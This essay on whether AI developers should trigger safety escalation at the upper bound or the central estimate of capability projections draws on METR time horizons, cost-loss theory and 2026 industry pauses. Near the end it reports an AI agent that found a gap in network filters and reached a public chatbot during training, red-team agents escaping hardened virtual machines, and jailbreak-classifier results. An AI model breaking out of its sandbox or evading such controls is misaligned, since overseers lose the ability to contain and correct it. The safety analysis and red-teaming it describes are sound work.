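# Should AI developers escalate on the upper bound of a capability projection or on its central estimate?

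## What is the choice between a central estimate and an upper bound?

Companies that build the most capable AI models commit in advance to act when a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning that it can do certain dangerous things. Safeguards take months to build, so a company that wants them ready in time has to estimate what its future models will be able to do, and every such estimate has a margin of error. The company can escalate when its central estimate, or best guess, reaches the threshold, or earlier, when the upper bound of the margin does. The same data can therefore require action under one rule and not the other.

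### Thresholds, lead time and escalation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes one possible capability threshold in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds. A system would cross it if it could provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers could instead set limits on the computing power that goes into a model, or on the estimated risk of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared these options. Computing power is easy to measure and forecast but is a very imperfect proxy for danger. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. The paper recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, as most safety policies do.

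Companies tend to describe these thresholds in words. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. A projection needs a number, so somebody has to judge which test score corresponds to the description, and that judgement can be wrong too.

One reason to project capabilities, rather than test each finished model and act on the result, is that severe risks may take "significant resources and lead-time" to address before a release, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic warned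 that this was a research problem whose progress "may be hard to predict". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, about seven and a half months later and ahead of a January 2027 target. If capabilities double every four months, they nearly quadruple in that time.

The other reason is that a model that greatly speeds up AI research, or that can keep itself running outside human control, could cause harm before release, while it is still inside the company. A test of the finished model would come too late to prevent that harm.

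Escalation ranges from light steps, such as repeating the tests or reporting to the board, to heavy ones, such as requiring new security measures, delaying a release or pausing training. Companies already take some of these steps on incomplete evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security, and a pace of development tied to the new safeguards. One of the two developments behind the announcement was "preliminary evidence" that an upcoming model might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. According to Zinner, Anthropic determined in November that it had met its AI research threshold, and based that decision on what it expected from future models.

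### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure for leading systems called the time horizon, which is well suited to projection. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the average of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

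METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, stresses that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI can work by itself. It also doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

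Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which makes the doubling a natural but imperfect unit of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is because longer tasks are barely harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, while each doubling outside that range adds about the same difficulty.

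### Three bands that look alike

People attach ranges to time horizons for at least three purposes, and the ranges look identical on a chart.

A confidence interval describes how well evaluators know the ability of an existing model. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of that width comes from the choice of tasks, since a different sample would have given a different score. Evaluators give every model much the same tasks, so the errors tend to run in the same direction. They can therefore compare two models more confidently than they can judge how good either one is, but they need the second judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

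The published intervals also omit uncertainty about how long each task takes a human, because METR treats those times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty in a reanalysis and found that the intervals widened by 14%, while growth rates hardly changed. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the ordinary differences between people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, that shift equals nearly five months of progress.

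A prediction interval concerns a model that nobody has built yet, so it has to account for the measurement error just described, uncertainty about how fast horizons are growing, and the tendency of individual models to land above or below the trend. The growth rate alone matters a good deal. With its original task set, METR (2026) estimated a long-run doubling time of 196 days, with an interval from 162 to 223. Horizons would double about 2.3 times a year at the fast end of that interval and 1.6 times at the slow end. More tests of today's model would do little to narrow that gap.

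For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also projected time horizons forward by resampling its data many times and extending the trend from each sample. The 97.5th percentile of the results for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the model's measured horizon. METR called this a worst-case estimate, but one in forty of the simulated futures came out higher, and the simulation assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

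A forecaster's subjective range reflects one person's beliefs. It may start from a trend, but the forecaster can adjust it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described forecasting in January what the longest time horizon would be at the end of that year. The trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. Seven weeks later, after one strong new model, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours, although no formula had changed.

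Whether "the upper bound is below the threshold" therefore depends on which upper bound is meant. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the top of the confidence interval was under 6 hours and the top of the projection was over 13, so a 10-hour threshold would have been well above the first and well below the second. For a decision about safeguards that will take months to build, the relevant range is the one projected for the future date, whether it comes from a statistical model or a forecaster, and today's confidence interval is only one input to it.

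### Percentiles and a worked example

A percentile is a value with a given share of the probability at or below it. If the 90th percentile of a projection is 78 hours, the forecaster sees a 90% chance that the true figure will be 78 hours or less and a 10% chance that it will be higher. The 50th percentile is the median, the usual central estimate. An 80% uncertainty band runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and a 95% band from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. The true figure can therefore exceed an "upper bound" in this sense, and two people who use the term may mean quite different levels of caution.

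Suppose a developer's best model has a time horizon of 4 hours, a little below what the leading model managed at the end of 2025. Horizons double every 4 months. The developer has set its threshold at 64 hours, and its safeguards have a lead time of 12 months. (The threshold is invented. For comparison, METR judged in 2025 that even 20 hours was below what a model would need to pose a catastrophic risk through automated AI research or through escaping human control.)

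There are three doublings in twelve months, so the central projection is 4 × 2³ = 32 hours, half the threshold. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, measured in doublings, with a standard deviation of one doubling, the true figure has about a two-in-three chance of lying between 16 and 64 hours. That spread is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because Cotra's January range, for a date almost a year away, implies a standard deviation of slightly less than one doubling.

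On a bell curve the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, and the 97.5th lies 1.96 above. The upper bounds are therefore 32 × 2^1.28, or about 78 hours, and 32 × 2^1.96, or about 125 hours.

| Rule compares the threshold with | Projection for 12 months ahead | Does it fire today? | When it first fires, on a steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 32 hours | No | 4 months from now |
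| 90th percentile | about 78 hours | Yes | about 1 month ago |
| 97.5th percentile | about 125 hours | Yes | almost 4 months ago |

Both upper-bound rules trigger escalation, but the central rule does not. A developer that used the 80th percentile would get about 57 hours and would also not escalate for at least a few more weeks, even though it could truthfully say that it acts on an upper bound.

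The threshold is one standard deviation above the central projection, so the model has about a 16% chance of reaching it within 12 months. If the developer escalates today, that is the chance that the model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. If the developer waits for the central rule, it will start work in 4 months, when the model's horizon is 8 hours, and finish in month 16. On the central path, the model also reaches 64 hours in month 16, so the safeguards will be late if growth is any faster than expected. Growth is as likely to be faster than the median as slower.

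### The case for each rule

The case for the central estimate is that it is the developer's best guess, with no deliberate bias. Escalation takes money, time and senior people's attention, and in the example the odds are about five to one against the model reaching the threshold within the year. The middle of a distribution is also usually less sensitive to method than its edge. METR's own upper bound was 13 hours, but it acknowledged that there were many ways to do the projection and would say only that most of them put the upper bound below 20 hours.

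The case for the upper bound rests on the purpose of escalation, which is to have safeguards ready in time. A rule that waits for the median has an even chance of triggering too late. Someone who thinks a late alarm is far worse than a false one should prefer a higher percentile, because it makes a late alarm less likely.

How much better one choice is than the other depends on the ratio of the harm from a late alarm to the harm from a false one. Weighing those harms is partly a judgement about values, so better forecasting cannot settle it. Koessler and colleagues list the treatment of uncertainty among the normative trade-offs that anyone setting an acceptable level of risk has to face.

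One worry about upper-bound rules, even among people who accept this reasoning, is that staff will stop heeding the alarms. In the example, an escalation today has about an 84% chance of being a false alarm, meaning that the model will not reach the threshold within the 12 months. Staff who have worked through several false alarms may treat the next escalation as a formality.

The other worry is that the bands may be too wide to use. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 hours to 66. Even before any projection, the top of that interval is above the example's threshold of 64 hours, while the bottom is close to the example's starting point. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein on the figure: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Measurement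 has since become more difficult. METR now marks any reading above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in the rest of its title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". With bands this wide, an upper-bound rule may trigger escalation all the time, and a developer who would rather not act can cite the same width to argue that nobody really knows how capable the model is.

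## When does acting on the upper bound cost less?

Whether a developer should escalate on the upper bound depends on how likely a late alarm and a false alarm are and how bad each would be. The developer can use simple algebra to convert these quantities into the percentile of the projection to act on.

### From two costs to a percentile

Let p be the probability that a model reaches the threshold within the lead time. Write C_false for the cost of a false alarm and C_late for the cost of a late one. Each decision goes wrong in one case only:

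| Decision | Model reaches the threshold (probability p) | Model does not reach it (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate now | No error | C_false |
| Wait | C_late | No error |

Both costs include only what the developer would have saved with perfect foresight, so they exclude money spent on safeguards that turn out to be necessary.

On average, escalating costs (1 − p) × C_false and waiting costs p × C_late. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

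p × C_late > (1 − p) × C_false.

Moving every term with p to the left gives p × (C_false + C_late) > C_false, and so

p > C_false / (C_false + C_late).

The condition depends only on the ratio of the two costs, R = C_late / C_false, and becomes p > 1 / (1 + R). A developer that considers a late alarm nine times as bad as a false one (R = 9) should escalate once the chance of crossing exceeds one in ten.

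Escalating when the chance of crossing the threshold is at least 10% is the same as escalating when the projection's 90th percentile reaches the threshold. More generally, if a missed crossing costs R times as much as a needless escalation, the right percentile is R / (1 + R).

The table applies this to the example from the previous section, in which p is about 16%.

| Percentile that has to reach the threshold | Chance of crossing at which the developer escalates | Cost ratio | Decision today in the example |
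|---|---|---|---|
| 50th (central estimate) | 50% | 1 | Wait |
| 75th | 25% | 3 | Wait |
| 80th | 20% | 4 | Wait |
| 90th | 10% | 9 | Escalate |
| 95th | 5% | 19 | Escalate |
| 97.5th | 2.5% | 39 | Escalate |

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. Escalating today then does 0.84 units of harm on average. If failing to escalate when needed is 9 times as harmful as a false alarm, waiting does about 1.4 units of harm on average, so the developer should escalate. If it is 3 times as harmful, waiting does about 0.5 units and is the better choice. The two options are equally harmful at a ratio of about 5.3.

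Waiting for the central estimate to reach the threshold is the best rule only if a late alarm is exactly as bad as a false one. A developer that follows this rule is acting as if that were true, even if it has never compared the two.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) weakens the argument that the central estimate is neutral because it is the developer's best guess. It shows that no forecast is "best" until somebody decides how errors count. The median is best if losses are proportional to the size of the error and equal in both directions, while the mean is best if losses rise with the square of the error. In a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of an asset's value, a forecaster who knew exactly how the values were generated and reported the mean had a slightly higher average absolute error than one who predicted 0.05 every day.

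### How much warning a higher percentile buys

The same quantities show how much earlier an upper-bound rule fires. Measure the projection in doublings, and let σ be its standard deviation and z the number of standard deviations between the median and the chosen percentile. The central rule fires when the median reaches the threshold. The upper-bound rule fires when the median is still z × σ doublings short of it. If each doubling takes d months, the trend needs z × σ × d months to cover that distance, so

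extra warning = z × σ × d.

In the example, σ is one doubling and d is 4 months. The 90th percentile (z = 1.28) gives 5.1 months of extra warning and the 97.5th (z = 1.96) gives 7.8 months. If progress follows the central path, the safeguards will be ready that many months before a model reaches the threshold.

The extra warning grows in proportion to the width of the band. With a standard deviation of two doublings instead of one, the 97.5th-percentile rule fires almost 16 months before the central rule. The central rule fires when the best model has a horizon of 8 hours, while the 97.5th-percentile rule fires at about 2 hours with the narrower band and about half an hour with the wider one.

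Greater uncertainty also strengthens the case for escalating, as long as the central estimate is below the threshold. Doubling the standard deviation in the example raises p from 16% to 31%, so escalating has the lower expected cost at any cost ratio above 2.2. Halving it lowers p to about 2%, and the ratio would have to exceed 43. A developer that improves its forecasts can therefore escalate later.

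### Weather forecasts and newspaper sellers

Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the rule to a 1955 paper by the meteorologists Thompson and Brier. Their cost-loss model uses slightly different quantities. C is the price of protection, which the user pays whether or not bad weather comes, and L is the loss when bad weather strikes an unprotected user. The user should buy protection when the probability of bad weather exceeds C / L. A false alarm wastes C, while a late alarm costs L − C, because the user suffers the loss but saves the price of protection. The two costs add up to L, so C / L is the same fraction as before.

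Roulston and Smith apply the model to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers each spend an hour running to help, and their time is worth $10 an hour, the village loses $60. A wolf that kills three sheep worth $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf if he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to nine in ten of his cries might then be false. In the terms used here, the village has a cost ratio of 9.

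Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, explain how to get from probabilities to percentiles and test their methods on German forecasts of solar radiation. They require the forecast to be reliable. If the true value has exceeded a developer's "90th percentile" three times in ten, that figure is really a 70th percentile, and a developer that acts on it behaves as if the cost ratio were 2.3.

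Carter also noticed that a forecaster who gives a yes-or-no forecast, announcing rain whenever it is more likely than not, has taken C / L to be one half, which means that the two errors are equally bad. Such forecasts can be useless to people for whom one error is much worse than the other. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, compared a single detailed forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that yields probabilities, for rainfall above 5 mm in Europe in the summer of 2014. Users with a very high or very low C / L would have done better to ignore the single forecast and go by how often such rain usually falls. The ensemble was more useful than the single forecast at every ratio. A developer with a high C / L is in a similar position to those users if it has only a central estimate.

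The advantage isn't always large. Carter calculated what take-off and landing decisions at Seattle would have cost in the winter of 1965–66, given five-hour forecasts of cloud height. Minimising expected cost led to expenses of 10.3% of the losses at stake, compared with 10.9% for acting on the most likely weather category. Always preparing for one category worse than the forecast was the most expensive strategy, at 13.2%. So adding a safety margin without weighing the costs can be worse than having no margin.

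Economists know the same result from the newsvendor problem. A seller buys copies at $5 and sells them at $7. The seller loses $5 on each unsold copy and forgoes $2 on each missed sale, so the seller should stock up to the 29th percentile of demand (2 / 7), well below the median. In experiments, people in this position tend to order too close to average demand. If developers have the same habit, they will move towards the central estimate even after accepting that one error is worse than the other.

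The newsvendor version suits AI better in one respect. Unlike rain tomorrow, a growing capability will probably cross the threshold sooner or later, so the developer is choosing a date for its safeguards to be ready. If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the developer should aim for the date by which a model has a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold, which is the 90th-percentile rule again. On this view, many false alarms mean only that the safeguards were ready early. If the developer in the example escalates today and progress follows the central path, its safeguards will be ready four months before it needs them.

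### When harm grows with the overshoot

We have assumed so far that escalating late does a fixed amount of harm, or a fixed amount per month. But with some dangers, the harm depends heavily on how far a model goes past the threshold. A percentile shows how likely the model is to pass the threshold, but not how far past it the model may go.

Suppose two projections both give a 16% chance that the model crosses the threshold within the lead time. The first is the bell curve from the example. In the second, 2 of the 16 percentage points come from a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and the model ends up six doublings past the threshold. Suppose also that a late alarm does three times as much harm as a false one if the model only just crosses, and that the harm of a late alarm doubles with each further doubling. Averaged over the outcomes in which the model crosses, a late alarm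 is then about 4.6 times as harmful as a false one under the first projection and about 28 times as harmful under the second. At a 16% chance of crossing, escalating is better only if that ratio is above 5.3. The developer should therefore wait in the first case and escalate in the second, although a fixed-percentile rule would treat both cases the same way.

Gneiting shows that the best forecast is a percentile if the loss from an error grows in proportion to its size, and an expectile if the loss grows with the square of the error. Unlike a percentile, an expectile depends on how far away the outcomes in the tail are.

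The simplest fix is to keep the rule and use the average harm over all the crossing scenarios as C_late. A developer could instead escalate on the average of the tail, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, and not on the percentile where the tail begins. But Gneiting showed that no scoring method can reliably compare forecasts of that average, on its own, with what later happened. This is a serious drawback for a company that wants outsiders to check its projections, since they can check a 90th percentile by counting how often the true value exceeds it.

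The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the tail of a distribution can matter more than all the rest of it. He starts from the difficulty of learning about rare events from limited data. A forecaster who knows the spread of a bell curve can neglect its far tail, where probabilities shrink very quickly, but one who has to estimate the spread must allow for it being larger than it looks. That allowance turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a much fatter tail.

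Weitzman put the chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming at about 5% and the chance of more than 20°C at about 1%, though he called these figures "wildly uncertain". Under common assumptions about risk aversion, the harm from such extreme warming grows faster than its probability shrinks. The expected loss is then unlimited unless somebody caps it by deciding how bad the loss of civilisation would be, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. With one set of numbers, it would be worth giving up 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of catastrophe.

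Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. It treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, so it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact. The tail may also have a physical limit. Nordhaus used ice-core records to derive a ceiling of around 12°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. The worst outcomes are relevant to a decision only if the decision can change them. If no safeguard would work against a model six doublings past the threshold, that scenario is no reason to start building safeguards early, though it might be a reason to slow down.

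Nordhaus also describes a way to check whether a cutoff is good enough. A regulator that plans for the 100-year earthquake might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. It can repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance hardly changes, the 100-year cutoff was adequate. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, no cutoff gives a stable answer.

The same check works for a capability projection. The next table shows the extra warning compared with the central rule in the running example, first with a bell curve and then with Student's t on the same scale. The Student's t has three degrees of freedom, which is an arbitrary and severe choice.

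| Upper bound | Extra warning, bell curve | Extra warning, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 5.1 months | 6.6 months |
| 97.5th percentile | 7.8 months | 12.7 months |
| 99th percentile | 9.3 months | 18.2 months |
| 99.9th percentile | 12.4 months | 40.9 months |

Going from the 97.5th percentile to the 99.9th adds less than five months with the bell curve and more than two years with the fat tail, so the shape of the tail matters more than the choice between two high percentiles.

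Nobody has found a ceiling for AI capabilities like the one Nordhaus proposed for warming. But a short lead time limits the tail somewhat, because chips and data centres take a long time to build, though a breakthrough in algorithms could get round that limit. On balance, fat tails seem to be a reason to raise the estimate of C_late and test the decision at a second, higher percentile, rather than to abandon percentiles.

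### Waiting for better information

The derivation assumes that a developer escalates now or never, but a developer that waits a month will know more than it does today. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines this problem for land that people can develop but cannot restore. If a government may later learn how much the undeveloped land is worth, leaving it alone for now has a value beyond its expected benefits. This extra value is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

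The extra value belongs to whichever choice is easier to undo, and that is often escalating rather than waiting for the central estimate. A company can cancel a security project halfway through, but it cannot recall a pathogen that its model helped someone make or recover lead time that it has already let pass.

There are exceptions, because a policy can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD's example is equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is probably a long pause, which could permanently end its lead over competitors.

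Escalating in stages can combine some of the benefits of escalating now and waiting. Suppose that a false alarm costs 100 units and a late escalation costs 400. In the running example, full escalation costs 84 units on average and waiting costs 64, so the basic rule favours waiting. Now suppose that the first three months of work cost only 25 units and that new test results will arrive by the end of that period. The results have a 30% chance of raising the probability of crossing to 40%, and otherwise they will lower it to about 6%. If a developer starts today, continues if the probability rises and stops if it falls, the average cost is about 52 units, which is less than either alternative. These numbers are invented, and staging gains little if most of the expense comes in the first few weeks.

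The cost-loss rule is also harder to apply to irreversible harm, because the rule minimises the average cost of many repeated decisions. Carter observed that a business with little capital, which might not survive a run of losses, would want to protect itself more often than the rule recommends. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a catastrophe, because later good luck cannot make up for it.

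### When nobody knows the costs

C_late may include deaths from an attack that has never happened, so any figure for it will be rough. But a developer can't avoid weighing the costs by refusing to estimate them, because, as Ben Bouallègue and colleagues point out, choosing a percentile implicitly fixes their ratio. A company that uses the 80th percentile is treating a late alarm as four times as bad as a false one.

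Working backwards in this way gives critics a specific judgment to dispute, such as whether a late alarm about biological weapons is only four times as bad as some months of unnecessary security work. Koessler and colleagues note that choosing a criterion for acceptable risk may reflect a particular ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. Some industries at least publish a numerical limit. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

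A rough estimate of the cost ratio is often enough. In the example, someone who thinks the ratio is 10 and someone who thinks it is 1,000 agree that the developer should escalate today, because both figures are above 5.3. If the tail is thin, the ratio also has little effect on timing. Raising it from 9 to 39 brings escalation forward by only 2.7 months.

If the developer is unsure of C_late, it should use the average of the possible values rather than the most likely one, because the expected cost of waiting is proportional to C_late. Suppose it thinks a late alarm is equally likely to be twice or 50 times as costly as a false one. The right ratio is then 26, which corresponds to the 96th percentile. A small chance of an enormous cost can therefore determine which percentile to use, and people who disagree about that chance will still disagree about the percentile.

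In practice, a company can look at its projection first and then choose a cost ratio that lets it carry on. Koessler and colleagues list protection against motivated reasoning as a benefit of setting risk thresholds. A cost ratio offers the same protection only if the company publishes it before it knows the projection.

### Risks on both sides

Escalating on an upper bound resembles the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay measures against it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong forms of this principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks. Banning a technology, for example, may push people towards a more dangerous substitute or deprive them of something that would have saved lives, so a principle that rules out every step that might do serious harm would rule out the ban as well as the technology.

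Weitzman saw a similar difficulty with the dismal theorem and asked whether it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". Nuclear power and geoengineering might reduce warming, but they also have low-probability dangers.

Delaying an AI model can also do harm. The model might have found flaws in hospital software before attackers did, or the delay might let a less careful competitor take the lead. Sunstein's objection is a good one against a developer that picks the highest percentile it can think of because that feels safest. It is much weaker against the cost-loss rule, because C_false already includes the harm done by escalating. The more harm an escalation would do, the lower the cost ratio and the lower the right percentile. If a false alarm were three times as harmful as a late one, the developer should wait until even the 25th percentile had reached the threshold.

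The objection still has some force for the heaviest steps. Repeating a set of tests harms almost nobody, so its cost ratio is high and the 97.5th percentile is easy to defend. For a long pause across the industry, if both errors might be catastrophic, a modest change in the assumptions can move the ratio from well above 1 to well below it, and the rule then gives no stable answer. A developer that uses one percentile for every escalation will therefore be too slow to take the light steps or too quick to take the heavy ones.

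## What do late and false alarms cost an AI developer?

Nobody has published a ratio between the costs of late and false alarms for a capability threshold. But AI companies have measured what some of their safeguards cost to run, and OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 give some idea of what a heavier response costs. There is less evidence on late alarms because none of the catastrophes the thresholds describe has happened yet, but it is fairly clear which losses a company could never repair.

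### What safeguards cost to run

The best figures are for constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each classifier is a smaller AI system that reads a conversation and blocks it if it breaks a set of written rules. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

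The prototype held out for two months against 183 people who spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, but it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

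Less than a year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a two-stage system that needs much less computation. A probe, which is a small calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes, checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more computation. People hired to attack the system made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%.

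| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, which checks questions and answers separately | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

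The refusal rate fell by only about a third in the side-by-side comparison. Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first study. The large saving is in computation, which makes a false alarm much less expensive. If a developer spends $100 million a month on running its model for customers and switches the classifiers on five months before it needs them, it wastes about $120 million with the 2025 version and about $5 million with the latest one.

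Some safeguards take more computation. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models in training and testing uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. That system checks for a wider range of behaviour, including data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

Average refusal rates are also a poor measure of what the worst-affected users lose. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all biology queries and had a less capable model answer them instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a more precise classifier had cut these substitutions by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic's tests showed that Fable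 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so this wasn't a false alarm. But if the tests had been wrong, the lost research would have been part of the harm from a false alarm.

Users may also lose trust in the developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised over Fable 5's safeguards on the development of frontier language models and agreed to make them visible to users. At the same time, Anthropic warned that people might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

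### What it costs to stop

Anthropic chose broad blocking for Fable 5 because the alternative was to hold the model back for "weeks or months". OpenAI has gone further and stopped training. In August 2026, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure.

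The second pause began with an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause ended on 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). During the pause, the company also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

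An eleven-day delay sets a developer back only slightly, even at the current pace. If time horizons double every four months, its models end up with a time horizon about 6% shorter than they would have had. A three-month halt would be much more serious, because the time horizons of competitors' models would grow by a factor of 1.7 in the meantime.

Neither pause was a false alarm. The September incident was real, and the August measures were justified. OpenAI imposed extra monitoring on 7 August because Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, and its *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that Astra did.

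The pauses are better evidence of what a developer loses when an alarm comes late. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption failed, the company had to either stop or continue without adequate protection. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company then used AI agents to test its defences, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. A developer that finds such holes a few months earlier can fix them while training continues elsewhere.

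### The argument against pausing alone

A pause sets a developer back more if its competitors keep going, and version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, is based on this point. Under the previous version, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

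Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on the actions of all developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It has also made commitments that apply when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following the recommendations.

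This argument affects both halves of the cost ratio. An unnecessary pause lets a less careful developer take the lead, which makes a false alarm more harmful. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's pause prevents only part of the harm, so failing to pause does less additional harm. The strongest version of the argument is that a lone pause makes the world less safe even when the model does cross the threshold. If that is true, a developer should not pause alone, whichever percentile of the projection it uses.

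A critic can reply that every developer, including the least careful, can reason this way, and that if they all do, nobody stops. IFP, a US think tank, describes the same problem in security spending, where a company that invests heavily on its own falls behind, and concludes that the government should lead the work. The companies also have a financial interest in the answer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares publicly when their approaches to safety diverged.

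The evidence from 2026 on whether competitors would press ahead is mixed. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as its safeguards held, and days later OpenAI announced that it had already slowed down. By late September the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown, although the summer's security incidents might have persuaded them anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that both labs had also signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes President Trump as saying the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

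Even if Anthropic is right about pauses, its argument is a reason to start tests, classifiers and most security work sooner, not to put them off. A company can do this work while it goes on training. A developer willing to stop can make up for a late alarm, if it notices in time, by halting until its safeguards are ready. One that has ruled out stopping alone lacks this fallback, so a late alarm will do it more harm.

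### What a late alarm loses for good

The clearest permanent loss is control over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. The developer can update its own service in days, but it can't change or shut down a stolen copy. If a developer publishes the weights and then discovers that the model was past the threshold, it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

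Thieves may not need the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways the techniques behind a model could leak, and some of those techniques are simple enough to pass on in a brief conversation. Such a leak could erode a developer's lead, which the argument against a unilateral pause is meant to protect.

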